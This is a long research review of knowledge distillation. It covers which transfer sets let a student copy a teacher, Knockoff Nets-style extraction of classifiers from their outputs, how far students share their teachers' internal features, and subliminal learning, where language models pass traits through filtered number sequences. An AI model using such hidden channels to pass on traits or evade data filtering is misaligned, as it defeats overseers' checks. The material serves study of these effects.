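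The proof limits ε to about this size or less, so it doesn't explain the success of the next-class set. Kumano and colleagues treat opposite labels separately, with an extra assumption based on experiments. They acknowledge that the limit on ε is much stricter than the limits researchers use in practice. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, gives a proof that doesn't require the images to have little in common and holds for any data distribution, but assumes very wide networks.

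An experiment in the earlier paper by Kumano and colleagues bears directly on the dispute with Wallace. They trained a teacher on random noise with random labels, so the data had no pattern to learn. They took fresh noise, altered it to push the teacher's predictions towards random targets, and trained a student on the result. With 10,000 altered noise images of 10,000 numbers each, the student gave the right label for 99% of the teacher's original training data, which it had never seen. A student trained on unaltered noise got about 50%, as expected from guessing.

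The data had no features that are useful on new data, so the alterations must have contained what the teacher had memorized. Wallace's result with 32 random points had suggested the same thing on a tiny scale. Adversarial examples can therefore pass on a teacher's knowledge whether or not it generalizes, which supports Wallace's view that the student is learning about the teacher. The claim by Ilyas and colleagues concerns photographs, where the students were accurate on images that neither network had trained on. That accuracy requires features that are useful beyond the teacher's training set, and the next-class result is the best evidence that standard alterations contain them.

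## Which inputs carry a model's knowledge to another

In the experiment by Kumano and colleagues, noise could carry what a teacher had memorized because it had been adversarially altered to change the teacher's predictions. Unaltered inputs can also carry a teacher's knowledge if the teacher's features vary across them. A label gives information about a feature only if changing the feature would change the label, so a transfer set in which a feature hardly varies can't pass that feature on.

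### What a transfer set has to do

Suppose that a teacher computes a logit from two features, $z = 2f_1 + 3f_2$, where $f_1$ measures stripes and $f_2$ measures feathers. What a student can learn from the teacher's logits depends on how the two features vary across the transfer set:

| Transfer set | Logits the student trains on | What the student can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes vary, no feathers | $2f_1$ | The weight for stripes |
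| Stripes vary, feathers always at 1 | $2f_1 + 3$ | The weight for stripes, plus a constant |
| Stripes and feathers always equal | $5f_1$ | Only the sum of the two weights |
| Stripes and feathers vary separately | $2f_1 + 3f_2$ | Both weights |

In the third case, a student that relied on stripes alone would fit every label. But for a striped animal without feathers ($f_1 = 1$, $f_2 = 0$), it would compute 5 where the teacher computes 2.

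A transfer set without any feathers can still be useful, because a network's features usually respond by degrees. A fern or a brush might raise $f_2$ a little, and the teacher's label would change accordingly. But the last hidden layer of an image classifier typically has hundreds of features, so the inputs must vary a lot to separate them.

A student that starts from random weights has to learn both how to compute the features from pixels and how the teacher combines them. A student already trained on other photographs may only need to learn how the teacher combines them.

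### Photographs from other datasets

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested unrelated photographs on four teachers. One recognized 256 kinds of object, one 200 species of bird and one 67 kinds of indoor scene. The fourth graded diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale from retinal scans. Each teacher labelled 60,000 pictures drawn at random from ImageNet or from OpenImages, another large collection of photographs. The students trained on soft labels at a temperature of 1. In the main comparison, all teachers and students were ResNet-34 networks.

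| Task | Teacher's accuracy | Student, teacher's own training images | Student, ImageNet | Student, OpenImages | Task's classes found in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 42% |
| Birds | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 1% |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 15% |
| Retinal scans | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 0% |

The students trained on ImageNet pictures reached between 82% and 96% of their teachers' accuracy. The bird result is less surprising than the 1% overlap makes it seem, because ImageNet contains many birds. For example, it has a general category for hummingbirds but doesn't distinguish the three species the teacher knew.

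The retinal scans are a stricter test because neither collection has a category resembling them. The student trained on ImageNet pictures recovered about 73% of the teacher's above-chance accuracy on the scans (chance is 20%), compared with 89% for birds. Everyday photographs therefore gave the student a lot of information about how the teacher classified retinal scans.

Training a student also took far fewer images when they were relevant. The bird teacher's own training set of about 6,000 images produced a slightly better student than 60,000 ImageNet images did.

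Many of the labels look absurd. ImageNet has no category for tomatoes, but in examples from *Knockoff Nets*, the object teacher gave one ImageNet picture a 96% probability of being a tomato. It gave another a 43% probability of being a tomato and a 12% probability of being a welding mask. These labels are wrong about the pictures, but they still show how strongly each picture triggers the features the teacher uses for tomatoes.

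The smaller probabilities contributed to this. When students of the object teacher received only hard labels, they reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy they had with soft labels. With the two largest probabilities they reached 91%, and with the five largest, 96%. Rounding every probability to two decimal places reduced accuracy by only about 1%. These losses are small compared with those in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, where students had to recover arbitrary memorized labels. A student of the object teacher could do well by learning roughly the same categories as the teacher.

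The main limitation of these results is that every teacher and student started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The students therefore had many useful features, some of them probably the same as the teacher's, before they received any of the teacher's labels. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), an independent study of the method, also built its students on pretrained networks. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the method worked even when the student had a different architecture, as long as both models were pretrained. The results are good evidence that a student can learn from unrelated photographs how to use features it already has, but weaker evidence that it can learn new features this way.

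Wallace's student models started from random weights, and his clothing pictures were enough to train one of them to recognize digits. But recognizing digits is much easier than telling 200 bird species apart.

### Labels spread over the classes

Nayak and colleagues (2020) tested random noise, synthetic images and unrelated photographs as transfer sets in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*. Their teachers were trained to classify digits, clothing, and the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. They report that arbitrary data can be surprisingly effective when the transfer set is "target-class balanced", which means the teacher assigns about the same number of inputs to each of its classes.

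A short calculation shows why balance matters. If a teacher with ten classes uses them equally often, each hard label carries 3.32 bits. Suppose instead that it assigns 99% of the inputs to one class and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. The information in each label falls to

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 \;-\; 0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{9} \;\approx\; 0.11 \text{ bits}$$

Ten thousand of these labels carry about 1,100 bits, compared with 33,200 for a balanced set. A student could also get 99% of them right by always giving the same answer.

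The teacher's labels on a transfer set need to vary for many different reasons, because balance across classes alone doesn't make the set useful. For example, a teacher might sort plain coloured squares evenly into ten classes, but these squares would show only how it responds to colour.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still balances the inputs by the teacher's predicted classes to make training more stable, though as a step in its method rather than a test of whether balancing helps.

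The alternative is to construct inputs for a particular teacher. According to Nayak and colleagues, earlier researchers either composed a synthetic set one input at a time or trained a second network to generate it. Both groups wanted to imitate the teacher's original training data.

A single photograph can supply enough variety. Asano and Saeed cut all the inputs for their student models from one picture, and the students still learned to classify ordinary photographs. A crowded street scene contains edges, textures, curves and colours in many combinations, and cropping it at different sizes and angles produces more. Most of these crops don't show any object that the student will later have to recognize.

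### Mixtures of real images and noise

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared how well a student learns a teacher's labels for real images and for noise. They trained a teacher on CIFAR-10, had it label a set that was half CIFAR-10 images and half Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve), and trained a ResNet-18 student on the whole set. In other versions, they replaced the noise with photographs from Tiny ImageNet, or replaced CIFAR-10 with images of digits or house numbers.

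The student learned the CIFAR-10 half about as well as a network trained directly on the original data. It learned the teacher's labels for the noise more slowly and less accurately. The difference was smaller when the real images were handwritten digits, possibly because that task is simpler.

This experiment shows that the teacher's behaviour on noise can be harder to learn than its behaviour on photographs. Half the student's inputs were photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the student would have learned about photographs from noise alone.

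Their theory explains how this can happen. Imagine that an input contains some of three patterns, and that the label is +1 if the number of patterns present is odd and −1 if it is even. The rule stays the same, but we can choose two kinds of input:

| Inputs | Chance of a +1 label if the first pattern is present | Chance of a +1 label if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| All three patterns appear together or not at all | 100% | 0% |
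| Each pattern appears at random, half the time | 50% | 50% |

With the first kind of input, each pattern predicts the label on its own, so training quickly strengthens the features that respond to these patterns. With the second, the label depends on all three patterns together and can't be predicted from any one of them, so training has no useful direction to follow in its first steps.

Shi and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn a broad family of rules when the inputs have suitable structure. Without that structure, no method that works from averages over examples, including the usual way of training neural networks, can do meaningfully better than guessing within a reasonable amount of computation. In a simulation with 100 possible patterns, five of which determined the label, the network achieved high accuracy on structured inputs and did about as well as guessing on inputs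 without that structure.

The labels for the random inputs still contain enough information to identify the odd-or-even rule, and solving a system of equations could recover it. The transfer set therefore affects both how much information the labels contain and whether training can use it. But an odd-or-even rule is an extreme case, and image classifiers probably depend on individual patterns much more directly.

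### Noise alone

The failed ResNet-18 reconstruction that Engstrom and colleagues cited comes from experiments with pure noise in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). Milli, Schmidt and colleagues trained students to match the outputs of teachers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, usually giving the student the same architecture as its teacher. Some students also received the teacher's gradients, which describe how its output responds to a small change in each pixel.

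The clearest comparison uses a network with two convolutional layers:

| Teacher's task | Inputs | Student's accuracy from predictions | Student's accuracy with gradients as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Images of digits | 95% with 1,000 inputs | 95% with 10 inputs |
| Digits | Gaussian noise | 71% with 10,000 inputs | 84% with 10 inputs |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images | Same as the teacher with 10,000 inputs | Same as the teacher with 100 inputs |
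| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 11% with 10,000 inputs | 50% with 10 inputs |

The CIFAR-10 student matched its teacher's accuracy when trained on 10,000 of the teacher's predictions for photographs, but did hardly better than guessing when trained on the same number of predictions for noise. Since the architecture and type of label were the same, the difference must come from the inputs.

When students also received the teacher's gradients, ten noise images were enough for 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the noise itself wasn't useless. The teacher's useful features affected how its output would change around those images, but the outputs themselves revealed very little about those features. Training on gradients isn't feature distillation, which uses only the teacher's predictions.

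The experiment doesn't rule out learning from noise, since ten thousand inputs is a modest number for learning to process photographs from scratch, and the digit student learned a good deal from noise. Milli and colleagues calculate that 784 predictions, one for each pixel of a digit, are enough to recover the simplest model, which has no hidden layer, whether the inputs are digits or noise. The kind of input matters much more for deeper networks.

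### Why noise can fail

Most features in an image classifier respond to arrangements of pixels, and independent noise rarely contains strong ones. Suppose that a feature takes the average brightness of the top half of a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and subtracts that of the bottom half. Let σ be the standard deviation of the pixel values. If an edge runs through the patch, with the top half σ above the mean and the bottom half σ below, the feature equals 2σ. In noise, each half averages 32 unrelated pixels, and the typical size of the difference is only

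$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{32}+\tfrac{1}{32}} \;=\; \tfrac{\sigma}{4}$$

The edge therefore produces a response eight times as large as the noise does. Features that depend on larger arrangements, such as an eye or a wheel, would vary even less in response to noise.

Later layers can reduce the differences further. A ResNet-18 averages each final feature over the whole image before computing the logits. Noise has the same statistical properties everywhere, so these averages can be almost identical for every noise image. The teacher may then give nearly all the images the same class, as in the unbalanced example above.

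Soft labels can record differences too small to change the predicted class. But soft labels alone weren't enough to make 10,000 noise images useful for CIFAR-10 in the experiment by Milli and colleagues, where the students trained on the teacher's full outputs.

Normalization may cause another problem. Many networks, including the standard ResNet-18, contain layers that rescale activations using averages recorded during training. If a student trains only on noise, these averages come from noise, so the layers may rescale photographs incorrectly during the test. Recomputing the averages on ordinary photographs, without any labels, would show how much of a student's failure comes from incorrect rescaling. Other causes probably contribute, because the small convolutional network also failed and its description mentions no such layers. Basic statistics can matter for other inputs too, since Wallace's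 digit student improved when he gave the clothing pictures the mean and spread of the digit images.

### Noise experiments from 2025 and 2026

In Behrens and Zdeborová's 2025 experiments, some students recovered their teachers completely from random inputs. The teachers had learned features that distinguish one random input from another, so their predictions varied across these inputs. How much a student can learn from inputs depends on how they relate to the teacher's features, not on whether they look realistic to people.

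In 2026, Brockers and colleagues came closer to the experiment by Milli and colleagues, because the teacher Brockers's group used had learned real digits. One change was to train the student on extra outputs that had no role in classifying digits. The teacher's digit outputs may be nearly the same for all noise inputs. Its training didn't push the extra outputs towards any particular value, so they may have varied more freely with its hidden features.

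The student that succeeded on handwritten digits also needed many noise images and had to keep suitable weights for its class outputs. Its success therefore doesn't overturn the negative result for CIFAR-10, where the student had to learn everything about the classes from the teacher's predictions. Handwritten digits are also much simpler than the photographs in CIFAR-10.

### Conditions that the successful cases share

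In all the successful cases, the inputs seem to have made many of the teacher's features vary, and the labels reflected those changes. Unrelated photographs do this because they share many edges, textures and shapes with the photographs in the teacher's task. Pictures of clothing contain strokes and curves that a digit classifier can respond to. Random inputs can work for a teacher that learned to tell random inputs apart.

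The labels also have to vary enough between inputs for the student to learn from them. Hard labels are enough when the inputs fall into many classes, as the clothing pictures presumably did. When most inputs fall into one class, the student needs soft labels or some other output that varies. A language model can even learn from number sequences generated by another, although the student's starting weights then matter a great deal.

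Finally, the student must be able to learn the features from these inputs. Pretraining made this easier for the students of the bird and retina teachers. Students that start from random weights can learn the features only if the inputs are structured or numerous enough.

These conditions fit the evidence, but the experiments rarely varied them one at a time. The comparison by Milli and colleagues comes closest because it changed only the inputs, though it didn't separate their variety from the balance of the labels. A more direct test would measure how much the teacher's last hidden layer varies within each of several transfer sets that have the same number of inputs and the same balance of classes. If the students' accuracy rose with that variation, the explanation would have much stronger support.

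## Whether the student acquires the same internal features

A student that classifies new images accurately may still rely on different cues from its teacher, or represent the same cues differently. The evidence for shared features is strongest in image classifiers with related architectures, where students learn some of the teacher's cues and seem to develop internal features more like the teacher's. Results for language models are more mixed.

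### Why equal outputs can hide different features

Suppose that a teacher has two hidden units, one for the brightness of the left half of a picture and one for the right. Call these values l and r. The teacher outputs their sum. Brightness is never negative, so ReLU units pass both values on unchanged. All of these students give the teacher's output for every picture:

| Student | Hidden units | Output |
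|---|---|---|
| Reordered | r and l | r + l |
| Rescaled | 10l and r | 0.1 × 10l + r |
| Merged | l + r | l + r |

The reordered and rescaled students still have the teacher's internal features. The merged student doesn't, because nothing in its hidden layer corresponds to the brightness of the left half alone. More of the teacher's predictions wouldn't help, since those predictions depend only on the sum.

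All three students at least respond to the same cues as the teacher. When the transfer set is limited, even the cues can differ. For example, a teacher might recognize dogs by their collars while its student recognizes them by their snouts.

Soft labels narrow the range of decision boundaries that fit the training examples. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* that a probability reflects how far an input lies from the teacher's decision boundary. Many boundaries can separate a few images of dogs from a few of cats, but far fewer also lie at the right distance from each image.

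### How to measure similarity

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of new inputs on which student and teacher choose the same class. It needs a careful baseline because agreement also depends on how accurate the two models are. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The least and most accurate can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the two most accurate must agree on at least 70%. A better baseline is the teacher's agreement with a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher.

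Researchers can also compare the two models' full soft labels, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Another test is to try adversarial examples made for the teacher on the student. If they fool the student more often than they fool an independently trained network, the student probably shares some of the teacher's weaknesses.

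To compare hidden layers, researchers often use centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Run the same n inputs through both networks. Let X be a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit in the teacher's layer, and let Y be the same for the student. After subtracting each column's mean, the simplest version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

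where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. It is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from a rotation or a change in overall scale.

If l and r vary independently and by the same amount, the reordered student in the example has a CKA of 1 with its teacher. The rescaled and merged students both score about 0.71, although only the merged one has lost a feature. Matching units one at a time distinguishes these two cases, because the teacher's unit for l has a correlation of 1 with its best match in the rescaled student and 0.71 in the merged one. But this method can miss a feature that the student spreads over several units, so neither measure is enough alone.

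### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Stanton and colleagues trained students on soft labels alone. In many of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as its teacher, so a perfect match was possible. They came close on handwritten digits, using a teacher that had trained on only 200 digits and was about 85% accurate. With enough unlabelled characters in the transfer set, a student agreed with this teacher on over 99% of test images, so it repeated nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

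Students had much more trouble matching their teachers on photographs. A ResNet-56 student and teacher agreed on less than 80% of CIFAR-100's test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 computer-generated images to the transfer set. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many ways of altering the training images raised agreement to only 86%. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well, so a large part of this agreement wasn't specific to the teacher.

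A shortage of labels doesn't fully explain the gap, because students also failed to match the labels they trained on. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way to the teacher or less still had low agreement after training, but those that started 37.5% of the way reached nearly 100%. So a perfect solution existed, but training from random weights didn't find it. Behrens and Zdeborová's students sometimes failed in a similar way, by memorizing soft labels instead of recovering the teacher.

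Stanton and colleagues also gave some students the weights that the teacher had started from, before any training:

| Student's starting weights | Agreement on test images | CKA, early layers | CKA, middle layers | CKA, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights | 77.2% | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| The teacher's starting weights | 77.1% | 0.951 | 0.937 | 0.890 |

Sharing an initialization made no difference to agreement. The increases in CKA are smaller than the variation between the ten runs. The table also shows that two networks can have a CKA of about 0.9 and still disagree on almost a quarter of images. Without the CKA of independently trained networks, we can't tell how much of the similarity came from distillation.

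*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation, although none agreed with them fully.

### Evidence that students inherit cues

Ojha and colleagues tested whether students acquire specific properties of their teacher. They trained students on both the teacher's soft labels and the true labels, then compared them with independent students trained only on the true labels. Any difference between the two groups should therefore come from the teacher.

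In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 teacher on images with randomly altered colours, so it learned to rely less on colour. A ResNet-18 student trained on the teacher's soft labels for ordinary images, without the altered versions. This and three other tests gave the following results:

| Test | Independent student | Student with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same class after a change of colour | 71.3% | 82.1% |
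| Fooled by the teacher's adversarial examples (three pairs of networks, CIFAR-100) | 31% to 42% | 43% to 52% |
| Similarity to the teacher's decision boundary on coloured digits, after training on grey ones | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy on a collection of photographs that only the teacher trained on | 54.3% | 71.8% |

The teacher gave the same class after a colour change 92.5% of the time, and the student acquired about half of the teacher's advantage over the independent student. The effect was much smaller when the teacher had no special training on colour, and soft labels made without a teacher helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the student learned something about how this particular teacher treats colour.

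The adversarial test had a similar control. Adversarial examples made for an unrelated network instead of the teacher fooled both kinds of student about equally often. Distilled students shared more of the teacher's weaknesses even when distillation hadn't made them more accurate.

Ojha and colleagues used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions of an image that influenced each network's prediction. On clearly more than half of 5,000 test images, the distilled student's regions were more similar to the teacher's than the independent student's were.

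These tests also help explain the low agreement that Stanton and colleagues found. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Ojha and colleagues likewise saw little difference between distilled and independent students in how often they agreed with the teacher, but the difference was larger on sketches, outlines and other unusual versions of the images. Independent networks already agree on most ordinary photographs, so testing only on those can miss a change in the cues a student uses.

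Distillation doesn't always pass a teacher's useful properties on to the student. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) finds that standard distillation fails to preserve a teacher's robustness to adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) reports that a student distilled from a robust teacher is still more robust than a normally trained network. Both can be true if the student acquires only part of the teacher's robustness.

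Whether the student acquires the teacher's features also depends on architecture. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network, the teacher's adversarial examples fooled distilled students about as often as independently trained ones. Distillation also barely moved the student's preference for shape over texture towards the teacher's.

There is also some evidence about cues in language models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) looks at interactions, which are combinations of parts of the input that jointly affect a prediction. Students trained with distillation shared more of the teacher's strongest interactions than students trained without it.

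### Internal features in image classifiers

Ojha and colleagues used CKA to compare seven layers of a ResNet-50 teacher with those of its ResNet-18 students. Training on soft labels made the student's layers more similar to the teacher's corresponding layers than those of a student trained without the teacher. It also increased similarity more than training the student to copy one of the teacher's middle layers. With a transformer as the teacher, only the output layer became more similar. The comparison used just 100 images.

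*What Do Students Learn?* counts shared features directly, with the method that Jiang and colleagues had used to compare independently trained networks. It compares 20 ResNet-152 teachers, 20 ResNet-18 students and 20 ResNet-18 networks trained without a teacher, all on CIFAR-100:

| Networks compared | Internal features in common |
|---|---|
| Students and teachers | 170 |
| Independent networks and teachers | 96 |
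| Independent networks and students | 132 |

The students had more in common with the much larger teachers than with independent networks of their own architecture. They also used about as many features per image (60) as the teachers (59), while the independent networks used 71.

This is the most direct evidence that distillation moves a classifier's internal features toward the teacher's. However, true labels made up 15% of the training penalty, and the counts compare whole groups of networks, so they don't show whether a student resembles its own teacher more than it resembles another ResNet-152. Some of the overlap could come from features that any more accurate network would learn.

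### Internal features in language models

Because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, researchers often study language models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a layer's activations x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

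Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping only a few features active at a time. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and researchers treat that direction as an internal feature.

A crosscoder extends this to several models. It produces one list of feature strengths for all of them but has a separate decoder for each. If a feature's vector is long in one model's decoder and almost zero in another's, the feature belongs mainly to the first model.

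Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on three Qwen models before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Most features appeared in both versions. The distilled models also had their own features, including some for checking a calculation and for noticing a possible mistake, often at the word "wait". Removing features more specific to the distilled model made words like "wait" much less likely in that model and had little effect on the original.

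Distillation therefore seems to have added features. But Baek and Tegmark didn't include DeepSeek-R1 itself in the comparison, so we don't know whether the new features match any of the teacher's.

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Yu, Ye and colleagues did include the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and then trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in it. Their crosscoders covered a middle layer of the teacher and of a student with 1.5 billion weights, both before and after the student's distillation. They repeated this with three teachers.

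Two of the teachers, each with 7 billion weights, had 42 and 30 features that belonged mainly to them. The student acquired none of these. Its average share in them was 0.19 both before and after distillation, on a scale where an equally shared feature would score 0.33. The student also didn't develop new features of its own.

The student used some existing features differently after distillation. With the third teacher, which was the same size as the student, a feature for "wait" became active 35% less often, and it was 34% less active in the teacher than in the original student. But overall, at least 98% of frequently used features changed by less than 20%.

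Yu and colleagues also showed that such changes can affect ability. In a separate experiment, training on teacher-written solutions before on-policy distillation raised the student's average score on three mathematics tests from 17.6% to 22.0%. When the researchers imposed the corresponding changes in feature use on the student that had skipped this step, without changing its weights, its accuracy came close to the better student's. Applying the changes to randomly shuffled features didn't help.

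The two studies may have reached different results because they used different training methods. Yu and colleagues cite other work in which training on solutions from a stronger model did add features. Their main student and at least two of its three teachers had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the student may have had most of the relevant features from the start. A crosscoder can also miss features that are rare or don't correspond to a single direction.

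A smaller student may have to reorganize what it learns. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared how GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and DistilGPT2, which has six, continue a sequence such as 1, 2, 3. The student had counterparts for several of the teacher's components, but it merged the work of two layers into one and lacked the teacher's component for detecting repeated items. It also relied more on each component that remained. Disabling the component that detects numbers reduced the student's preference for the right answer by 88%, compared with 33% for the teacher.

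Similar performance was a poor guide to similar internals. BERT and DistilBERT performed more similarly on this task than the GPT-2 pair did, but Haskins and Adams gave them a lower score for internal alignment (0.89 compared with 0.95). These results don't isolate the effect of a teacher's predictions, partly because DistilBERT's developers initialized it with some of BERT's layers.

Limited width also forces students to leave features out. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates that the language model Pythia-410M would need 1,065 to 1,186 activations per layer to represent its important features without overlap, but it has only 1,024. A narrower student has even less room, though it can still perform well because dropping about 25,000 of the least important features does little harm.

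### What theory says about neurons and features

Under strict conditions, matching a teacher's outputs forces a student to have the same neurons. A ReLU unit switches on at a boundary, and the network's output bends there. If a student matches the teacher's output everywhere, its output must bend in the same places. The position of each boundary determines a unit's incoming weights except for their overall scale.

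Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, prove a version of this for inputs that cover only part of the possible space, as natural images do. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the space that the inputs span, then for each eligible teacher neuron with weights $w_j^*$, some student neuron has weights $w_k$ such that

$$\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{X}}(w_k) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{X}}(w_j^*), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

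The two neurons therefore match up to a scale factor, but only in the directions in which the inputs vary. For example, if a corner pixel is always black, the student's weight for it can be anything. The networks may then disagree about an image where that pixel is bright. Yang and colleagues suggest that such differences help explain adversarial examples.

The proof assumes that both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and that the student trains on squared error. It also assumes infinitely many inputs and a gradient of zero at every input, which is stricter than ordinary convergence. The theorem covers a teacher neuron only if its boundary passes through a region where some student neuron is active. In the brightness example, the teacher's units switch on at zero brightness, which is the edge of the data, so the output never bends within the data and the theorem doesn't rule out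 the merged student.

Real training falls short of these conditions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports toy experiments in which even students as wide as their teacher didn't learn all of its neurons. Yang and colleagues found partial alignment between student and teacher in small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with stronger alignment when students trained on logits than on hard labels. After 300 epochs, students trained on logits gave the teacher's answer on 63% of images altered to make the two networks disagree, compared with 26% for those trained on hard labels. Wallace's students, which had only hard labels, may therefore have been less likely to develop their teachers' internal features.

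A different theory explains how a student can learn cues it would have missed if trained alone. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, assume that each class has several cues, any of which is enough to recognize it. For cars, the cues might be wheels and headlights, with most images showing both and some showing only one. A network that learns wheels first soon classifies most cars correctly, so little training signal remains for learning headlights.

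Suppose a student recognizes cars only by their wheels, but its teacher has learned to detect headlights, and some headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. The teacher then gives cars with those headlights a small probability of being cats. The student can't predict which cars get this probability from wheels alone, so matching the soft labels pushes it to learn about headlights.

If 10% of car images show only one cue, chosen at random, we can estimate the error rates:

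| Network | Cues learned | Cars misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | One | 5% |
| Student of one such network | Its own and its teacher's, which are the same half the time | 2.5% |
| Student of a large ensemble | Both | About 0% |

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a smoothed form of ReLU, trained on artificial data with this structure and many classes. It supports the claim that soft labels can pass on cues, but real photographs may not have this structure so clearly. The student also learns the cue with its own neurons, which needn't match the teacher's.

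Someone with access to the teacher's weights can extract more. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines distillation as replacing a trained model with a simpler one that gives nearly the same answers, and studies how much data and computation this takes. He proves that distilling a model can take far fewer resources than learning the same task from scratch. One of his algorithms turns a neural network into an explicit decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to an answer. It assumes that such a tree exists and that the network represents the tree's intermediate steps as directions in its activations. Because this algorithm uses the network's internals, it doesn't show that a student could recover the same structure from predictions alone.

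### Which claim holds in which setting

| Setting | Same outputs | Same cues | Same internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear teacher with enough soft labels | Yes | Yes | No hidden features to compare |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units, under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for inputs like the training data | Yes, up to order and scale, for eligible neurons |
| Image classifiers with related architectures | Partly | Partly, with good controls | Partly, with weaker controls |
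| Transformer teacher and convolutional student | Partly | Little sign of it in most tests | Little sign of it |
| On-policy distillation of a pretrained language model | Closer to the teacher | Not tested directly | No new ones, but some change in how the student uses shared ones |

The best-supported claim about trained image classifiers is that a student uses some of its teacher's cues. Engstrom and colleagues meant something close to this by feature distillation, though "some of the same features" would be more accurate than "the same features". Most of the evidence comes from students trained on both soft labels and true labels. Wallace's students had neither, so it's still unclear how far they shared their teachers' cues or internal features.

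## Traits that language models pass on through unrelated text

A student language model can acquire a trait of its teacher by training on text that the teacher wrote, even when the text doesn't mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment, in which a teacher told to love owls wrote number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too.

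### From a system prompt to a list of numbers

Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) to tell the teacher that it loved a certain animal and thought about that animal all the time. They then asked the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers.

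Next they discarded replies in the wrong format and had another language model reject sequences with a possible link to the animal. For cats, a link could be the number 9, because of a cat's nine lives, or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard character code.

The student was a fresh copy of the original model. The researchers trained it on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the teacher's system prompt, and then asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was. A model's "preference" here means only how often it names the animal.

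The numbers in the replies are hard labels. The transfer set is unrelated to the test, as in Wallace's experiment with pictures of clothing. But Wallace's student trained on the same ten outputs that it later used for digits, while this student never trains on the name of an animal. Brockers and colleagues ran a more similar experiment, in which students learned to read digits by matching outputs that were not used to classify them.

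A teacher can pass on a persona as well as a favourite animal. Blank and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a pirate persona. The student's description of a typical day was in pirate slang and mentioned plundering and drinking. Traits can also pass through code, written reasoning and paraphrases of ordinary text.

The effect doesn't appear with every model or trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, which they trained through OpenAI's service. In an open Qwen model, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

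### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different initializations. They also offered a theoretical reason, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes. Under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initialization in a direction aligned with the teacher.

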